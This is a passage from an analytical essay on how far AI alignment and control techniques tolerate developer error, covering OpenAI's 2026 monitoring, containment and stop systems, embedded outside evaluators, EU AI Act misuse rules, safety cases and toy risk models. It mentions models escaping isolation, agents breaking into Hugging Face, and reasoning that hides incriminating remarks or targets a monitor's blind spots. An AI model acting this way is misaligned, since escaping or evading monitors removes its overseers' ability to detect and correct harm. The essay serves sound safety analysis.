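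He calls these practices the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in an unfamiliar setting, but says he doesn't know what they would look like for advanced AI. He also thinks AI companies lack the capability, culture and time for such engineering, and mostly lack the desire.

One reader suggested the more modest goal of making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain at high speed. His reply is good for AI that runs companies by itself, but weaker for the mistakes that matter here, because a training pipeline is much more ordinary than the model it produces. Engineers can specify what a grader may read and test whether it reads anything else.

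### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI rewrote many of its procedures after some of its models got out of isolated environments in 2026 and into outside systems. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also conceded that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools.

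In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, whereas with GPT-4o, testers with a vague worry would have had to make the case for stopping.

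OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The essay on low-competence scenarios raised the concern that companies would reject a technique over a cost one-tenth as large. OpenAI did accept the cost, but only after a serious incident. A commenter on the essay had hoped for something like this, a near miss bad enough to make organizations more careful, but expected tired and rushed individuals to keep reversing signs.

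In November, OpenAI described the whole system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, four kinds of protection overlap: the model's own alignment, limits on what it can access, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert somebody.

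If the four failed independently, with chances p₁ to p₄, the chance that all of them fail would be

p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

which gets small quickly. An ordinary error can break that independence. Suppose that training accidentally teaches a model to leave incriminating remarks out of its reasoning. Monitoring then gets worse, and so do the alignment tests that rely on reading the same reasoning, and nobody sees two alarms because both have gone quiet for the same reason. OpenAI does test how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before release.

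The best parts of the new system tolerate error because they no longer depend on individual care. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a figure that engineers of Byrnes's kind would recognize as a specification. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If the control system goes down, the output of frontier models in research stops too. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that a single compromised service doesn't open a path to the internet.

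OpenAI states that, at the current level of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during training it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Yudkowsky wanted this sort of caution. But once employees start to use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI then relies more heavily on the model's alignment. The company has become much better at stopping a model. It is harder to tell from what it has published whether it has become equally careful about the training data and scoring code that determine the model's goals.

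A written argument for the safety of each training run might help with that. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Even an imperfect safety case would force somebody to write down the conditions its argument depends on, which would make them easier to check.

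### Outsiders inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every use. The gaps OpenAI admitted in its monitoring support this argument, since no test of a finished model could have found them.

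In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months there studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether reasoning about doing so would be detectable (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). If outside reviewers had done similar work in early 2025, they might have asked why no OpenAI evaluation tracked sycophancy.

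Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

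The limits on conversation may matter more than they seem to for catching ordinary errors. Outsiders need candid staff and the freedom to choose whom to ask if they are to expose a muddled policy, as METR helped to do at Anthropic. Finding a bug that nobody has noticed requires access to training code and data and enough time to read them, and six weeks is short for that. But an outsider who asks to see what a grader receives may prompt the company to look for the first time.

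In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because credible groups would do valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow, but he also judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right. Apollo Research had already warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Embedding outside evaluators is itself a safety technique, and a company can apply it badly.

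### When AI systems do more of the work

The checks are improving, but the amount of work to check is growing. NPR mentions a recent outside report that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. OpenAI gives the volume of unreviewed work as one reason for its strict controls on research. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually, and the company once had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem.

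The number of mistakes that survive in a system is roughly

work done × mistakes per unit of work × share of mistakes that nobody notices

The number of uncaught mistakes at an AI company depends on how much work it does, how often that work contains a mistake, and what share of the mistakes go uncaught. If the company does twice as much work, it has to halve one of the other two factors to keep the number the same. Better outside review and monitoring reduce the share of mistakes that go uncaught. Faster work by AI systems increases the amount of work and could raise or lower the other two factors.

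AI systems will probably help developers apply their techniques more carefully. Many of the accidents of the past two years were easy to find, but nobody had looked because the work was tedious and wasn't assigned to anyone. A model can read every sample that every grader receives, at any hour, and doesn't skip steps to meet a deadline. OpenAI already uses its models to attack its own containment continually, and expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defense against other models.

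Dickens writes that every leading company plans to use AI to help solve alignment, and warns that the more work people hand over, the harder it is for them to tell whether it is going well. In late 2025 a commenter told Hubinger that alignment was much easier than expected, partly because each aligned model could help to align the next. Hubinger replied that he was still worried, partly because Anthropic still relied extensively on people to review models directly for alignment problems. That review is most likely to shrink if AI systems produce more than people can read.

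The mistakes may also become harder to notice. An engineer who misunderstands a policy usually works on one part of a system, and a colleague who understood it differently may catch the error. If one model writes the scoring code for hundreds of training environments, it may misread the policy the same way in all of them, and another copy of that model may approve the code because it shares the misreading. Having a different model review the code would help, as would having people inspect a random sample.

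On present evidence, developers are getting more careful fastest about conditions that a machine can check, such as whether a model can reach the internet or whether a grader has received the model's reasoning. AI reviewers will probably add to this care. These reviewers may help much less with judgments like the one about the GPT-4o update, where some testers sensed a problem but couldn't name it. An AI reviewer that checked the update against a written list of known risks would also have approved it, unless the list included flattery.

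## How much error should a technique survive before it is called solved?

A company that makes few mistakes can safely use a more fragile technique than a company that makes many. So anyone who calls an alignment problem solved has to say whose mistakes the solution survives. They could require it to work only when people apply it correctly, when a particular kind of organization applies it, after any foreseeable mistake, or even when the least careful developer able to build the system uses it. These four standards are an informal way of sorting the arguments.

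### Correct use, and correct use by whom

Under the most lenient standard, a technique only has to work when people apply it correctly. The 2019 method of learning from human preferences meets this standard despite the reversed sign, which was a mistake in applying the method. Training GPT-2 on a sentiment score with no penalty for drifting from the original model does not, because it produced near-gibberish even when done correctly. Researchers need this standard because there is little point in making a method robust before it works at all. But a company can't use it to predict what will happen when its own staff apply the method.

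A stricter standard requires a claim that a technique works to specify who will use it and under what conditions, as safety engineers have long done. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition under which a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A laboratory that relied on reading its models' reasoning could make its claim on the condition that it checks every training environment, and the claim would no longer hold if it stopped checking.

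It is easy to leave the conditions for a safety argument vague, and nobody can check whether a company meets conditions that it hasn't written down. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and others, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind wrote that the argument covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Gmail, Android and Chrome. They also couldn't tell whether the argument covered harm from plain mistakes, and they wanted DeepMind to say what behavior would make it invalid. They praised the document as unusually explicit, though they were not sure that DeepMind had used it for any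 real decision.

### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to plan for people who don't follow the instructions. *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is whatever the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour".

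Under *Article 9*, the provider has to:

- estimate the risks under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and keep doing so throughout the system's life
- remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control what it can't remove, and give the organizations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training
- consider how much knowledge and experience it can expect those organizations to have
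- bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level
- test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it set beforehand.

This duty covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which *Article 6* divides into two groups. The first is AI products, and safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under existing EU product laws. The second is systems for listed uses, with exceptions for minor tasks such as narrow procedural ones. The listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty will apply to systems for listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

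General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude come under separate rules. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, not AI systems. *Article 9* therefore would not have required Anthropic to plan for an engineer who lets a grader see a model's reasoning. The Act's concept of misuse doesn't fit that accident anyway, because misuse concerns people who use a finished system, and the accident happened inside the company developing one.

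The idea still carries over if we treat the alignment technique as the product and the AI developer as its user. Anyone who proposes reading a model's reasoning must then expect some engineer to pass a whole transcript, reasoning included, to a grader, and anyone who proposes inoculation prompting must expect someone to leave the permission in the prompt. A technique does not meet this standard if its only protection against such slips is a sentence in the instructions and a better design is available. It does meet the standard if it fails only after a bizarre mistake, or if it has a known weakness that nobody can yet design out and the remaining risk is acceptable.

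"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a hard standard to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists it among the concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines unclearly. The Act's definition is nearly circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behavior. What people can foresee also changes. Before Qi and colleagues published their results in 2023, a company could reasonably have assumed that safety training would survive fine-tuning on harmless data, but afterward it couldn't. It makes sense for a law about blame to depend on what people could foresee, but it is odd for a technique to go from passing to failing a test of whether it works when the technique itself hasn't changed.

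*Recital 65* also says that providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. This exception would matter a great deal for alignment, because additional training is often the obvious remedy for a language model.

### The least careful developer

A failure in one company's most capable model could hurt people who have never dealt with that company. That is why one might require a technique to work even for the least careful developer able to build such a model. Carlsmith's definition of success is much weaker, since one careful developer can meet it while a rival is about to lose control of its own model.

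If a technique counted as solved only when it worked for the least careful developer, almost none of the techniques in use would pass. Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders required audits that two of the richest AI companies neglected for a long time, so a sloppier company would be unlikely to manage it. A technique would have to work more or less by default, the way the ReLU let people without special skill train deep networks. Taken literally, no technique could meet this standard, because the least careful developer may not bother with alignment at all. The standard makes sense only if we limit it to developers who try to apply the technique but do it badly.

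Governments can influence who the least careful developer is. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests licensing, which would let a regulator block a deployment that poses more risk than society will accept. It also recommends strong security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that reckless groups can't steal a system and deploy it. Measures like these could allow a technique to meet the standard without being changed. Falling costs make the standard harder to meet, because they let more developers build the same system.

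### A precise technique and a forgiving one

A simple model shows how much the choice of standard matters. Let u be the chance that a serious error occurs in applying a technique and nobody catches it. Let a be the chance of failure under correct use, and b the chance of failure after an uncaught error. Then

total risk = (1 − u) · a + u · b

Take two techniques with invented numbers. Technique A fails only 0.1% of the time under correct use but 50% of the time after an uncaught error. Technique B fails 1% of the time under correct use and 2% after an uncaught error. If u is 5%, the totals are

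A: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.6%

B: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%

B looks ten times worse than A in a careful laboratory test but is less than half as risky in this company. A's total risk is 0.1% plus 49.9% of u, and B's is 1% plus 1% of u, so they are equal when u is 0.9/48.9, or about 1.8%. A is the better choice only for a company that lets fewer errors through than that.

| Chance of an uncaught error (u) | Total risk with A | Total risk with B |
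|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct use) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.05% |
| 50% (a very careless developer) | 25% | 1.5% |

Better design lowers b, and better process lowers u. If a company used A with u at 5%, the total would still be 2.5% even if A never failed under correct use (a = 0). If the company published only its correct-use figure of 0.1%, it would understate its risk by a factor of 26.

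A risk that one company could accept may be too high for a whole industry. If 20 developers independently used B with u at 5%, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9895²⁰, or about 19%. With A, it would be about 41%. How tolerable these risks are depends on whether a failure means a bad product or a catastrophe.

The model doesn't include a method for estimating any of these numbers. Laboratory studies can estimate a, but b varies with the kind and size of error, and u is hard to measure because uncaught errors don't appear in a company's records.

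### What a claim of "solved" could state

A developer that wanted to make an honest claim could state who the technique is for, which errors it tolerates and how large they may be, how somebody would notice each error, and what happened when testers introduced those errors on purpose. This list is a synthesis, not a proposal from any one source. Misuse-resistant encryption comes closest to meeting it, because its designers say exactly what remains secure after a repeated nonce. Here is how such a claim might look for reading a model's reasoning, again with invented details:

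| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended user | A developer that saves everything its graders receive and scans all of it automatically |
| Errors tolerated | A fault that exposes the reasoning in up to 0.1% of training episodes, spread over many kinds of task, but not one concentrated in tasks about misuse |
| How somebody would notice | The scan finds the fault within a day, and training stops until an engineer has explained it |
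| Deliberate tests | Engineers expose a test model's reasoning at 0.1% and at higher shares, then check whether it still admits to rare bad intentions |

No developer could make this claim today, because nobody has published the experiment in the last row. Writing the claim down is still useful because it shows which experiment is missing.

A safety case could support the claim. Its main arguments would follow the model: the technique rarely fails when people apply it as designed, staff rarely make the listed errors without somebody noticing, and those errors do limited damage. Another argument would have to address unlisted errors. This structure is also a synthesis, but others have worked out several of its parts.

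Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI research assistant trained through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. They don't assume that the assistant will be perfect. They argue that it would be wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, and that this many errors couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome where the company uses it, in an offline datacenter that the company regularly resets. They call such a setting low-stakes, which means roughly that

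ρ · k is small compared with everything at stake

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is how long the system runs before it trains again. They also distinguish between kinds of error. If human judges make random mistakes, these should wash out over the course of training, so the developer has to show only that the judges' systematic mistakes are small. That is a good example of stating which errors a technique tolerates.

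However, most of the errors this sketch covers are made by the model or the judges. Buhl and colleagues discuss more briefly whether the developer carries out its own work correctly. For instance, they want evidence that the developer has correctly configured the training that continues while the assistant is in use, so that updates come often enough and reach every copy. A safety case about ordinary error would need similar evidence for every important step. Buhl and colleagues also don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch.

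Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI concentrate on the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they passed tests. They want a safety case to cover a system from the start of development until its retirement, and they recommend hazard logs, in which an organization records each danger and what it is doing about it. At Anthropic or OpenAI, an entry reading "graders may see the reasoning" would have made someone responsible for checking whether they could.

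The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case likewise argue that tests of a product aren't enough without evidence about the process and organization behind it. They point out that severe harm doesn't require a scheming AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

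Under British safety regulation, Feakins and colleagues explain, whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", but may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This rule gives a way to decide when a developer has done enough without having to agree on a single acceptable number. By this standard, Anthropic probably did too little to prevent the leaks of reasoning into graders, since Redwood guessed that a reasonably reliable check would take a couple of person-weeks, which is very little for a company of that size.

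### Making mistakes on purpose

Researchers already introduce errors on purpose to estimate b. A developer could use the same method to learn about u, which is the chance that an error occurs multiplied by the chance that nobody catches it. Managers could have an engineer secretly break some training environments in a rehearsal run, then count how many the usual checks catch.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the checks find 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones. They caught three quarters of the planted errors, so they probably caught about three quarters of the real ones, which would leave about 2 undiscovered. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder to find, because engineers can plant only errors they have thought of.

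A planted error also has to reach the place where it could do damage. *EAST* (2026) tested AI-controlled robots in simulation. In 1,600 runs with a planted fault, the robot broke at least one safety requirement in 699. In another 531, it met the intended hazard and broke none. Some of the remaining runs never produced the hazard, although the researchers had confirmed that the fault was in place. Only the 531 runs are evidence that the robot coped, and a tester who counted every run without a violation as a success would overstate its error tolerance. The researchers also did 1,600 runs with no real fault, and none set off a false alarm. An alignment test likewise needs to check that the planted error had a chance to do damage and to include runs without a real error. If engineers expose a model's reasoning to a grader and the model never writes anything incriminating in those episodes, they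 can't tell from the result whether exposure suppresses admissions.

Other tests start from a finished model with a flaw in it. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained a collection of models to have hidden behaviors so that they could compare tools for finding them. The paper describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. A developer that wants to find flaws it introduced by accident should therefore keep its training data searchable and let outside auditors see it. The exercise was harder than a real audit in that the researchers had trained the model not to reveal its objective, but probably easier in that the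 teams expected to find something.

The people who approve a model can also be tested. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that decision-makers under time pressure will approve safety cases they don't understand, especially when an AI wrote them. They have designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain the reasoning behind a decision, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, but have not yet tried them on anyone. To test whether decision-makers can challenge a safety case, an evaluator could plant an error in it and see whether they find it. OpenAI could try this with the structured safety documents it has started to ask for before training runs.

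### Is this the right bar?

A demand for error tolerance could keep useful techniques out of use. Developers have learned a great deal from reading models' reasoning, for example, even though that technique is fragile. A company may use a technique that nobody calls solved, just as doctors prescribe the pill knowing that about 7% of its users become pregnant within a year. But regulators might require companies to use only techniques that count as solved. A very careful company with u at 1% would then have to replace technique A with technique B, and its total risk would rise from 0.6% to 1.01%. Regulators should therefore limit total risk rather than b alone.

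People may also become careless if they know that a technique tolerates mistakes. With technique B this couldn't cancel the benefit, because even a company that made an uncaught error every time would face a risk of 2%, less than the 2.6% it had with A. A less tolerant technique could lose its advantage. If b were 20% and a were still 1%, the total risk would be 1.95% at the old error rate of 5%, but it would reach A's 2.6% if u rose to about 8.4%. Careless habits can also spread to errors that the technique doesn't tolerate; for example, a programmer who stops worrying about nonces may stop worrying about keys.

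Nobody can write a complete list of the errors a technique should tolerate. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) examines an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers usually test alignment by first naming the behaviors that could lead to an incident, but standard tests did not measure most of the behaviors that occurred in this one. The researchers could reproduce them only because they knew what to look for, and even then it took a lot of work. Mistakes by staff are surely just as hard to list in advance. Before 2019, hardly anyone would have listed a reversed sign that left the text fluent.

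An incomplete list of errors is better than none if the claim covers only the errors on it. Developers can extend the list after each incident, much as the EU's *Article 9* requires providers to evaluate new risks discovered after a system is on the market. They can also add protections that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as saved copies of earlier models and a reliable way to stop a run. These protections help with unlisted errors, but only after somebody notices a problem.

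A capable AI system may also seek out an error that would otherwise have been harmless. Suppose a monitor misses one out of every thousand kinds of action. If a model's bad actions were scattered at random across these kinds, the monitor would miss about 0.1% of them. A model that wanted to avoid detection and knew about the gap would choose the missed kind every time. Experiments on weaker models would then give far too low a value for b, and b would rise as models improved, even if the technique and the error stayed the same.

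Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome, as if the system were an extremely competent adversary, and then try to show that the setting limits the damage. This is much safer than relying on an average taken from experiments. But it restricts the system to settings where even its worst errors can't do much damage, which rules out many of the most profitable uses.

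Some people think no degree of tolerance would be enough for superintelligence. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No", but adds that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic. If that is right, both a and b are close to 100% for such a system with today's methods, and comparing A with B is pointless. The comparison is useful only for systems that fail some of the time, which includes every model that companies have released.

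### When better alignment leads to more deployment

Techniques that partly work can also do harm by persuading developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that a developer has no reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful in many ways, and the developer has a huge incentive to deploy it although nobody can yet trust it. Krueger calls this range of partial alignment the "ditch of danger".

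The incentive to deploy is too strong because the developer collects the profit while everyone shares the risk. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of about 8,000 deaths. An owner who counted only the risk to their own life would hardly notice it. Krueger says he would like to think he wouldn't deploy such a system, but if systems like it exist, he says, we will probably all die very quickly.

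Guest and colleagues describe the same problem as a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. They add that alignment work can create a false sense of security. They still consider the work extremely valuable and expect that governments and others can deal with these problems well enough.

Krueger's argument applies to error tolerance too. At u = 5%, switching from technique A to technique B cuts the risk of each deployment by a factor of about 2.5. If the switch led developers to deploy more than 2.5 times as many systems of the same kind, the expected number of failures would rise. This could happen because an error-tolerant technique makes deployment possible for companies that would have failed visibly with a fragile one. But companies already deploy powerful models with fragile techniques, and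 where they would deploy anyway, a more error-tolerant technique makes failure less likely.

The argument matters most for claims that assume correct use. A developer that tells its board the risk is 0.1%, when its own errors raise it to 2.6%, is likely to deploy sooner than it should. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger writes that people invented the word "alignment" for the problem of making an AI that you can safely delegate to and trust not to act against you. A developer that has met only the correct-use standard hasn't solved that problem, and calling it solved would give the developer one more reason to deploy. Reporting the total risk honestly would remove that reason, but the developer would still profit from deploying, so someone else would still need to approve the decision.
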